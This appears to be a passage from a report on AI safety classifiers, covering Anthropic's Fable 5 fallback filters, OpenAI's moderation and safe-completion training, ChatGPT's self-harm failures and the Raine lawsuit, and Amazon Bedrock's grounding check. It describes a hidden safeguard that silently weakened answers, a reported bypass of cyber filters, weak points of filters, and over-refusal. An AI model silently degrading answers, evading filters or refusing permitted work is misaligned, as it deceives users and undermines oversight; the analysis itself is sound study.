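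Fallback strengthens the case for a strict filter because it makes each false positive less harmful. Hu's formula measures the harm from a guard model's errors in units of one wrongly blocked answer. If getting a weaker model's answer is only a fifth as bad as getting no answer, an operator can accept five times as many false positives for the same total harm. An answer from Opus 4.8 may be nearly as good for someone who writes emails, but it may be little better than a refusal for a researcher who pays for Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 can't solve the problem.

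Anthropic's argument about time is convincing for the first weeks, but it gets weaker the longer a broad filter stays in place. Its argument about catastrophe still holds after that, but Anthropic has not published an estimate of how many dangerous requests the extra margin catches, and without one we can't use the argument to decide how wide the margin should be.

### What happens when a request falls back

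In Anthropic's apps, fallback is automatic, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API have to switch fallback on. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that without fallback, a flagged request returns a refusal, with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" if one is available. The refusal has the status code normally used for success, so a program that checks only for error codes could mistake it for an ordinary answer. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded and fallback fails, the user gets no answer, whereas Azure OpenAI lets content through unfiltered when its filter fails.

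Developers must ask for fallback in every request, including those sent by a "retry" button or by a second model working on part of the task. If they forget the setting in one place, users get refusals that seem random.

The filter can also trigger partway through an answer. Anthropic then keeps the text Fable 5 has already written, and Opus 4.8 continues from there. The user doesn't see text disappear, which can happen in Microsoft's asynchronous mode. But any harmful text written before the flag also stays on the screen, so the exchange classifier has to flag a dangerous answer early.

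After a fallback, the rest of the conversation normally stays with the weaker model. Switching back often triggers the filter again, because the classifier reads the whole conversation, including the flagged message. One false positive can therefore affect many later answers, so the number of flags understates how much of the user's work the weaker model does.

Text outside the user's own messages can also trigger a flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for two newer models with similar filters, notes that the checks also cover files, search results and the model's stored memory. A request to summarize a harmless-looking report may trigger a fallback because of a paragraph on page 40. Users of the two newer models can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or choose a weaker model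 themselves.

### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. When this safeguard triggered, Fable 5 gave a less useful answer without notifying the user or handing the request to another model.

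The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original description, which Anthropic has since removed from the system card. The description lists three methods: changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's activations to shift its behaviour, and fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters. Unlike an output filter, these methods change how the model writes its answer.

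Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate for those organisations could be much higher. If they sent 1% of all traffic, for example, the safeguard would affect about 3% of their requests.

AI researchers, including some who usually agree with Anthropic on safety, objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's, and that this would increase the imbalance of power.

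By 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as those on biology and cybersecurity did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible filter takes time to build because people can test it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. The company said an invisible filter could have a narrower target, so it was able to release one quickly with very few false positives. It warned that false positives might increase after the change.

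This explanation is coherent, but it leaves out how much more harm an invisible false positive does than a visible one. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question, use another model or complain. A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may trust it, and a researcher may publish test results for a weakened model. Anthropic would also lose the complaints it needs to correct the filter, and nobody outside the company could check its claim of very few false positives.

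Anthropic made the safeguard visible but still restricts the topic for others, so Howard's objection still applies. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction.

### A stricter cyber filter and a narrower biology filter

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cyber classifier.

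According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique the researchers reported in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the company doesn't say how much more often. Even a small increase could matter because programming is a common use. For every 200,000 routine coding requests, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate would send 200 more to the weaker model.

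Anthropic says the behaviour it now blocks was routine defensive work that less capable models could also do. If so, blocking it prevents little harm directly and causes more false positives for programmers. The company justifies blocking it anyway as a way to preserve its safety margin. While that margin is intact, someone who gets slightly past the filter should reach only requests that are probably harmless.

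Anthropic loosened the biology filter on 7 August. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and help health professionals with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

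The roughly 85% drop in biology fallbacks after the update gives a rough idea of how imprecise the launch filter was. If the fallbacks that disappeared were all harmless, at most about 15% of the original flags were for requests Anthropic still wanted to block. That share could be higher if the new classifier misses some dangerous requests the old one caught. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it has not published the miss rates from before and after the update. Without both error rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive policy.

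Anthropic's billing rules are another clue to how often the filters make mistakes. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the filter blocked before the model wrote anything. According to the later help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, it now charges for such requests if the biology, distillation or AI-development filter blocks them. (Distillation here means extracting a model's reasoning, for example to train a competing model.) Anthropic explains that these categories have the lowest false positive rates, as of September 2026, and that charging helps to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. Blocked cyber requests remain free, which implies that the cyber filter still has more false positives. Customers may now have to pay for harmless requests that the other three filters block by mistake.

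Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved organisations access to models with fewer restrictions. Verification helps because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same question, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. But the programmes help only people whose organisations apply and qualify, which leaves out students and independent programmers.

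### How refusals, classifiers and later analysis divide the work

Anthropic adds a third layer to safety training and classifiers: staff and software look for patterns of misuse afterwards.

Safety training covers the widest range of topics. Anthropic tested the models on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5, without the deployment filters, responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them, and Fable 5, with its filters on, to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The filters had no measurable effect because most of the requests fell outside the few topics the filters cover. An operator worried about insults or advice on fraud would gain little from filters like these.

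The classifiers flag requests far more often on the topics they are built to cover. Fable 5's cyber filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software. The test did not include attempts to evade the filter. The flags came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done a fair amount of work by then.

Safety training also causes very few wrong refusals in these models. Mythos 5 refused only 0.03% of harmless test prompts on sensitive subjects, so the filters probably caused most of the complaints about Fable 5. A test that counts refusals can easily miss harmless requests that the filters flag by mistake, because the user still gets an answer from the weaker model.

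Later analysis can detect misuse that no single exchange reveals. For example, someone could split a dangerous project into dozens of requests that each look ordinary. To detect this, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee views it. The analysis comes too late to withhold an answer, but it can uncover missed attacks and false positives, which the company can use to improve the classifiers. Keeping this data reduces privacy for every customer, not only for those whose requests trigger a flag.

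When the main model changes, a text classifier can usually be used with the new one straight away because it reads only words, but a probe can't. The probe's weights were learned for specific numbers inside one model. In another model, the number in the same position may represent something else, or there may be more or fewer numbers. Even further training of the same model can shift the numbers enough to make the probe unreliable.

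The developer therefore has to fit a new probe for each model. When Anthropic invited the public to test its cyber safeguards on Opus 4.8, it used the same text classifier as for Fable 5 but trained a new probe on Opus 4.8 with the same data. Training a probe takes little compute, but the developer also has to recheck the thresholds. The probe determines which exchanges reach the classifier and supplies more than half of the final score, so a poorly fitted probe could raise both the miss rate and the false positive rate even with an unchanged classifier.

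## ChatGPT, moderation scores and a model trained to limit its own answers

OpenAI offers developers a free classifier for harmful text and images, and runs separate classifiers on ChatGPT. Conversations about suicide and self-harm are difficult for both. A blunt refusal may leave a person in distress without help, a missed warning can be fatal, and a correct flag doesn't help unless it leads to action. Since August 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to give limited answers to many requests that earlier models refused, which probably makes output filtering harder.

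### The moderation endpoint

The public classifier, called the moderation endpoint, scores text or images sent by developers from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, including harassment, hate, violence, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. It also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the classifier flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't.

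Three categories concern self-harm. The first covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts it, the second covers statements by people who are harming themselves or intend to, and the third covers instructions and encouragement. The distinction is useful because a user who states an intention to self-harm needs help, while a chatbot's instructions for self-harm should always be blocked.

Developers can request moderation scores together with a generated answer, but the endpoint doesn't block anything. The model writes the answer as usual, and the developer decides what to do with it. If the service streams its answers, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, so a developer who wants users to see only checked text has to hold back the whole answer until then. If the check fails, the response contains an error instead of scores, and a service that ignores the error lets the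 unchecked answer through.

OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A service that automatically blocked every flagged answer might block a message urging the user to call a suicide hotline. OpenAI recommends that developers instead treat the scores as signals for their own policies.

A score of 0 can also mean that the classifier did not check the input for that category. Seven of the 13 categories cover only text, so an image sent without text always scores 0 in them. The self-harm categories also cover images.

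OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and tells developers that they may have to readjust their thresholds. Developers can also request a dated version from September 2024 by name, which should keep their scores stable. Perspective API never gave its users this option. According to OpenAI, the September 2024 version was more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages.

### How OpenAI found rare examples

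*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early version of the classifier. Harmful examples were scarce. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so labelling 10,000 random prompts would have produced about four examples.

The team used the existing classifier to choose which texts people should label. Some were still picked at random, some had scored above a threshold, and some had scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This method found up to 22 times as many harmful examples, which would raise the four to as many as 88.

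The method can miss harmful texts that the classifier scores near 0, because they can reach the labellers only through the random sample, where such texts are very rare. To partly make up for this, the team had GPT-3 write synthetic examples from templates that varied the narrator, style and situation. One template banned the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would learn to recognise the subject without it.

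Synthetic examples also helped reduce bias. Earlier versions of the classifier had confidently labeled the words "black women." as hateful. The team added 69,000 examples that applied the same negative descriptions to groups of people and to objects such as blankets, so that neither the description nor the group was enough to predict the label. The classifier's score on hateful content, roughly its precision averaged over all thresholds, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

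The 2022 definition of self-harm covered graphic descriptions and expressions of support. A calm statement of a plan to self-harm did not clearly fit this definition, which may be why the current endpoint has a separate category for intent.

### Where ChatGPT's safeguards fell short

The classifiers inside ChatGPT differ from the public endpoint. OpenAI (2025) says they check text, images and audio in real time, whereas the endpoint doesn't accept audio. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT also uses the classifiers to automatically block answers they identify as contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users.

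OpenAI published that account on 26 August 2025 and acknowledged two weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards. The model's safety training could degrade in long conversations, so ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first expressed intent but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. The classifiers also failed to block some content, usually because they underestimated how severe it was.

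These weaknesses make each other worse. Suppose the model breaks its rules in 0.1% of answers early in a conversation and 2% late in a long one, and the filter catches 90% of the bad answers. Users then see bad answers 0.01% of the time early on and 0.2% later, 20 times as often, even though the filter is equally accurate throughout. If the filter also underestimates severity in the later messages and catches only 60% of the bad answers there, users see them 0.8% of the time.

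OpenAI said it was adjusting the classifiers' thresholds. Lower thresholds would catch harmful answers that had narrowly passed, but not one that scored 0.01. To catch that one, OpenAI would have to retrain the classifier or give it more of the conversation.

### The Raine family's allegations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on the day the company published its account. They allege, in a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. PPC Land reports that 23 scored above 90% and that, according to the lawsuit, no safeguard ended the conversations or directed Adam to human help.

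If these figures are right, a threshold set too high is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even a 90% threshold would have triggered 23 times. The parents allege that OpenAI uses the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

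The parents also allege that detection failed. Courthouse News quotes their claim that the last relevant photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk on OpenAI's Moderation API. That API is a public endpoint separate from ChatGPT's internal classifiers, so its score would not show how those classifiers rated the photograph.

The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed later, blames a change in the model's instructions. It alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". Under such a policy, a self-harm flag would have no obvious consequence. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language.

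In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

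More than 100 referrals would be evidence that the safety training often worked, but not of what OpenAI's systems did with the flags. The family counts 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, but that figure is also hard to interpret because a referral to a suicide hotline is likely to mention suicide too.

No court has yet decided who is right. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among the lawsuits that California has joined into one proceeding. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge in charge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers on 4 August 2026, so the court was still organising the litigation almost a year after the Raines sued.

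Others have sued since. Eight state attorneys general announced suits on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The same week, LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reported another family's similar allegation that OpenAI was able to flag dangerous conversations and did not intervene.

### Detecting a problem and acting on it

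A harmful message gets no response if the classifier misses it, or if the classifier flags it and nothing happens. If the action rate is the share of correct flags that lead to an intervention, then:

share of harmful messages without a response = 1 − catch rate × action rate

With a catch rate of 90% and an action rate of 10%, 91% of harmful messages lead to no action. Raising the catch rate to 99% with a better classifier would lower this only to 90.1%. Keeping the old classifier and raising the action rate to 90% would lower it to 19%. The usual tests on labelled text measure only the catch rate. To measure the action rate, an operator has to sample flags and trace what the user saw next.

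A single flag is weak grounds for drastic action. Suppose 0.04% of users are at risk, borrowing the 2022 figure for prompts, and a filter flags 90% of their messages and 1% of everyone else's. A user with one flagged message then has only a 3.5% chance of being at risk. Ending the conversation after every flag would cut off many novelists, students and worried friends.

Repeated flags are much stronger evidence. Each flag multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.01, or 90, so a user with two flagged messages in a row has a 76% chance of being at risk. This overstates the probability because it assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, and a novelist writing about suicide may trigger it in every chapter. Even so, an operator who never combines a user's flags loses useful information.

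The threshold can also depend on the action a flag triggers. If the flag is wrong, showing a hotline number does little harm, so its threshold can be low, but alerting a parent or the police is a serious intrusion. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its staff reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others and could refer imminent threats to the police, but that it did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy.

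### Routing and safety summaries

OpenAI has since added actions between doing nothing and blocking. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. These models should handle the conversation better, whereas Anthropic's fallback is to a weaker model. A false positive in OpenAI's system therefore probably does little more than slow the answer.

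OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fall short of its standards by 65–80%. That figure appears to apply to the retrained default model, so it is little evidence of how well the router works.

OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. Parents could already receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use.

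OpenAI developed safety summaries for risks that build up slowly. A model trained for the task writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. Without the notes, an ordinary-looking question in a new chat would not reveal what the user had written the week before. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company keeps the notes only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

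OpenAI tested these updates on simulated high-risk conversations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, the improvements were 39% and 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before the change, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most of the difficult cases unsafe.

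The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The lower factuality score is a concern because a false note about a user could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in later chats. But in ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

### Safe-completion training

The 2026 updates build on safe-completion training, a method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI had previously taught models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse, whereas the new training is based on an assessment of the answer.

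Refusal training makes the result depend too much on how the user phrases the request. Yuan and colleagues used two wordings to ask o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began with "Tell me how to". Given the engineering version, GPT-5 declined to provide the specific figures, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

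Judging requests also leads to over-refusal. A model trained to refuse every question that could help an attacker will refuse students and researchers who ask the same questions. An output filter can't correct this, because the model hasn't produced an answer for the filter to let through.

Safe-completion training starts with examples of three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly, gives general guidance where the details would be dangerous, and refuses with an explanation and alternatives where even a partial answer would be unsafe. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer as follows:

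reward = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has an s of 0, so it receives no reward, however helpful it is. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. A complete manual might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview of well-known methods, which OpenAI's policy allows, might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The bare refusal gets a low reward because it is unhelpful, so OpenAI doesn't need the separate penalty on refusals that Alibaba used with Qwen3Guard.

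Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety limits, but the formula lets a gain in helpfulness make up for a loss of safety. A slightly too detailed overview with an h of 0.8 and an s of 0.8 would get a reward of 0.64, more than the fully compliant one. Extra detail raises the reward whenever helpfulness rises by a larger proportion than safety falls. To impose a firm limit, a developer could set the reward to 0 for any s below a chosen value.

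### What the experiments found

The team made two comparisons. The controlled one used two models that were similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and differed only in their safety training. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. It is closer to what users experienced, but the two models also differed in many ways besides safety training.

Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times each, and a reasoning model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those with a possible legitimate or harmful purpose) and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the rest, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal acts.

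In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain is due to the scale, on which a bare refusal always scores 1, so a model trained to refuse malicious requests had to score poorly. The gains on harmless and dual-use prompts were small, but they better indicate what ordinary users would notice.

People outside OpenAI also compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing the company's policy. The rest of the helpfulness judgements were ties.

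| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining mistakes were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so the number of serious ones fell as well. The controlled comparison showed a similar shift to milder mistakes.

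### Filtering partial answers

A model that either refuses or complies is fairly easy to filter, because most of its acceptable answers to dangerous requests are short apologies and its bad answers are full of dangerous detail. After safe-completion training, an acceptable answer and a bad one may cover the same subject in the same vocabulary and differ only in how specific they are, so the filter has to judge how much detail is too much.

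Suppose a model responds to 1,000 dangerous requests with 900 refusals and 100 fully harmful answers. A filter that flags 1% of the refusals and 90% of the harmful answers makes 9 wrong flags and 90 correct ones, and misses 10 harmful answers. Suppose another model responds to the same requests with 900 acceptable partial answers and 100 that are slightly too detailed. These are harder to tell apart, so the filter flags 10% of the acceptable answers and 60% of the overly detailed ones. It makes 90 wrong flags and 60 correct ones, and misses 40 overly detailed answers. Its precision on these requests falls from 91% to 40%.

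Users may still be safer, because the 40 missed answers do less total harm than the 10 if each of the 40 is less than a quarter as harmful as each of the 10. But the filter now also blocks 90 useful answers that the new training was meant to produce.

These error rates are invented. Yuan and colleagues did not test an output filter on their models' answers, so their results don't show how large the effect is. An operator could measure it by having people label a sample of partial answers under the model's own policy, then comparing the filter's error rates on those answers with its rates on refusals and full answers.

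The model's policy and the filter's may also conflict. OpenAI's safe-completion policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work because the overview doesn't make theft materially easier. The moderation endpoint's category for illegal acts covers advice or instructions on committing them, and OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example. The filter could therefore flag an overview that the model has learned to write. A guard that takes a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, would let the operator give the filter the same rules as the model.

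The grader that supplies s during training already rates degree, but also using it as the output filter would have the same drawback as using Qwen3Guard for both training and filtering.

*ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for steering a model's responses, also makes refusals more useful, but it keeps a clear boundary between answering and refusing. The model still refuses, then adds explanations and constructive alternatives. These responses should be easier to filter because they contain little of the restricted material, but they would give less help to a researcher whose question has a safe partial answer.

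## Amazon Bedrock's grounding check, which compares an answer with its sources

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running language models, offers a check that scores how well an answer agrees with documents the operator supplies. A filter for invented facts needs something to compare the answer with, and many business chatbots already answer from such documents. Filters for dangerous text, like those on ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5, let through wrong answers that are polite and harmless.

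### Answering from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The main model then writes its answer from the passages. GOV.UK Chat works this way. An operator can update the answers by editing the documents, without retraining the model.

RAG reduces invented facts but doesn't eliminate them. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gives figures from RAGTruth, a public collection of RAG answers in which people marked the unsupported words. GPT-4 wrote something unsupported in 9.3% of its answers and Mistral-7B in 55.8%. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones probably do better. A model can invent a name or date even when the correct one is in the passages it received (Jia, Fang and colleagues, *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination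 Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026).

### What Amazon's check does

The operator's software gives Bedrock the source text, the user's question and the answer. Bedrock returns a grounding score between 0 and 1 and a second score for the answer's relevance to the question. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* illustrates the grounding score with a source in which London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" should get a low grounding score, even though every word appears in the source.

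The operator sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99, and Bedrock blocks answers that score below it. The user then sees a message that the operator wrote in advance. The operator can also tell Bedrock to report low scores without blocking the answers. Raising this threshold blocks more answers, whereas raising the threshold of a toxicity filter blocks fewer. AWS suggests a high threshold for customer-facing financial services, where few inaccurate answers are acceptable.

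The check accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 characters for the question and 5,000 characters for the answer. The answer limit is about 800 words, so an operator would have to check longer answers in parts, as with Perspective API.

Bedrock has two versions of the check, called tiers. Classic, the default, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. If an airline's assistant begins an answer with "I'm sorry for your loss", the condolence could lower the score because the fare rules don't contain it. Standard penalizes inferences and conversational phrases less, and its scores vary less when the same answer is worded differently.

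The Classic and Standard tiers can score the same answer differently, so an operator who switches has to test the threshold again. A developer can also switch by accident, because Bedrock resets a Standard check to Classic if an update leaves out the tier setting. The filter may then suddenly start blocking friendly answers.

Amazon's documentation doesn't describe the model that computes the score, how the model combines several statements into one number, or how often it is wrong. When Amazon launched the check in 2024, it claimed that the check reduced hallucinations by as much as 75% on RAG and summarisation tasks, according to Tech Brew's *Amazon’s new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024). That figure is the best case, and it means little without a false positive rate, since a filter that blocked every answer would remove 100% of hallucinations.

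### How a detector can compare two texts

Researchers have published several detectors that also check an answer against its sources, and their designs suggest what a score like Amazon's might measure. Most of them test for entailment, which means that the claim must be true whenever the source is. "The monthly fee is $10" entails "the account isn't free", but not "the account is cheaper than its rivals".

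An answer usually makes several claims, so some detectors split it up first. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a rule-based program to separate the claims. They then ask a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, whether the source supports each one, and calculate a score from the probabilities of its possible answers:

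support = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

This is the same calculation that turns Llama Guard's "safe" or "unsafe" into a score.

Jia and colleagues go further and check individual names, numbers and noun phrases against the passages. They warn that an invented detail can look supported just because it shares keywords with the source. Their method therefore recalculates the support after small changes, such as stripping the punctuation or removing the best-matching passage, and treats support that disappears as unreliable. But a true detail found in only one passage may also look doubtful.

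Other detectors mark individual words, which shows a human reviewer where to look. LettuceDetect, a small model trained on RAGTruth, scores every token of the answer in a single pass, and the highest token score can serve as the score for the whole answer. Rathmayr and colleagues point out that such detectors rely on the surface of the text and can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never stated.

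Their own detector, the Grounding Probe, is an activation probe that reads the activations of a separate model, called the observer, which processes the source, the question and the finished answer but writes nothing. An operator can therefore check answers from a commercial model whose activations are inaccessible. Anthropic's probe for Claude, by contrast, reads the activations of the model that writes the answer, so the company has to train a new probe for each model.

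The probe takes the observer's activations from a layer near the middle and averages them over the tokens of the answer. It reduces this average, a list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers depending on the observer, to 512 numbers, x₁ to x₅₁₂, and combines them:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂ + b

probability of unsupported content = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets the weights w₁ to w₅₁₂ and the constant b. The reduction to 512 numbers limits how closely the probe can fit its training data. Without this reduction, and with default settings, the probe almost memorised the training answers and did much worse on new ones.

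### Results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains 15,090 answers for training detectors and 2,700 for testing them. The test answers are split equally between three tasks (question answering, summarizing and describing structured data) and equally between six models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2). An answer counts as unsupported if human annotators marked any part of it, which they did for 34.9% of the test answers.

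Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsupported answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The table shows the results from Rathmayr and colleagues.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
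| Qwen2.5 3B, asked directly | 0.661 | 23.9% |
| MiniCheck, a small entailment model | 0.663 | 57.7% |
| LettuceDetect (large) | 0.864 | 79.2% |
| Grounding Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 73.8% |
| Grounding Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 76.3% |
| Grounding Probe (14B) and LettuceDetect combined | 0.924 | 82.0% |

Most surprisingly, the probes outperformed the observer models' own verdicts. When the team asked the four observers whether an answer contained anything unsupported, their AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, while probes on the same models reached at least 0.879. The activations seem to hold information that the models don't use in their verdicts. But the team tried only one prompt and didn't tune it, and in Suleymanov's tests of guard models, a better instruction nearly doubled one model's F1. A well-prompted judge might close much of the gap.

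The probe ranks answers better than LettuceDetect but has a lower F1 at the standard threshold. The two detectors make different enough mistakes that a weighted average of their scores beats either one alone. Other teams report F1 scores of 81.8% and 83.9% on the same benchmark, so the best published detectors perform similarly.

These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work in a current service. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about 10% of which were unsupported, the F1 of the 14B probe fell to about 40% and that of the combination to between 56% and 58%. False alarms lower precision more when bad answers are rare. Mixing answers from the six models also makes them easier to rank, because a detector can raise its score just by recognising a weak model's style. When AUROC is calculated for each model separately and then averaged, the combination scores 0.896 instead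 of 0.924.

An operator who changes the main model can probably keep the probe. When Rathmayr's team left one of the six models out of the training data, the AUROC on that model's answers fell by no more than about 0.02. But changing the observer requires a new probe, because even loading the same observer at a different numerical precision lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) got similar results with a different method in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. They mainly measure how much of the observer's attention goes to the source as it processes the answer, on the theory that less goes there when the text is invented. Their seven observers, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, all had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 on RAGTruth. Size made little difference, so a small, cheap observer may be enough.

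Document length made more difference. Singh and colleagues trained their detectors on sources cut to 1,200 characters, then tested them on another collection, where sources averaged about 3,000. On that collection, the detectors were right 67% to 70% of the time, with supported and unsupported texts weighted equally. MiniCheck, which did badly in Rathmayr's test, scored 75%. RAGTruth's inputs are too short to show which detector is better for long documents. The longest in its test set is about 2,700 tokens, or roughly 11,000 characters, and Bedrock accepts sources nine times as long.

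### The Air Canada chatbot

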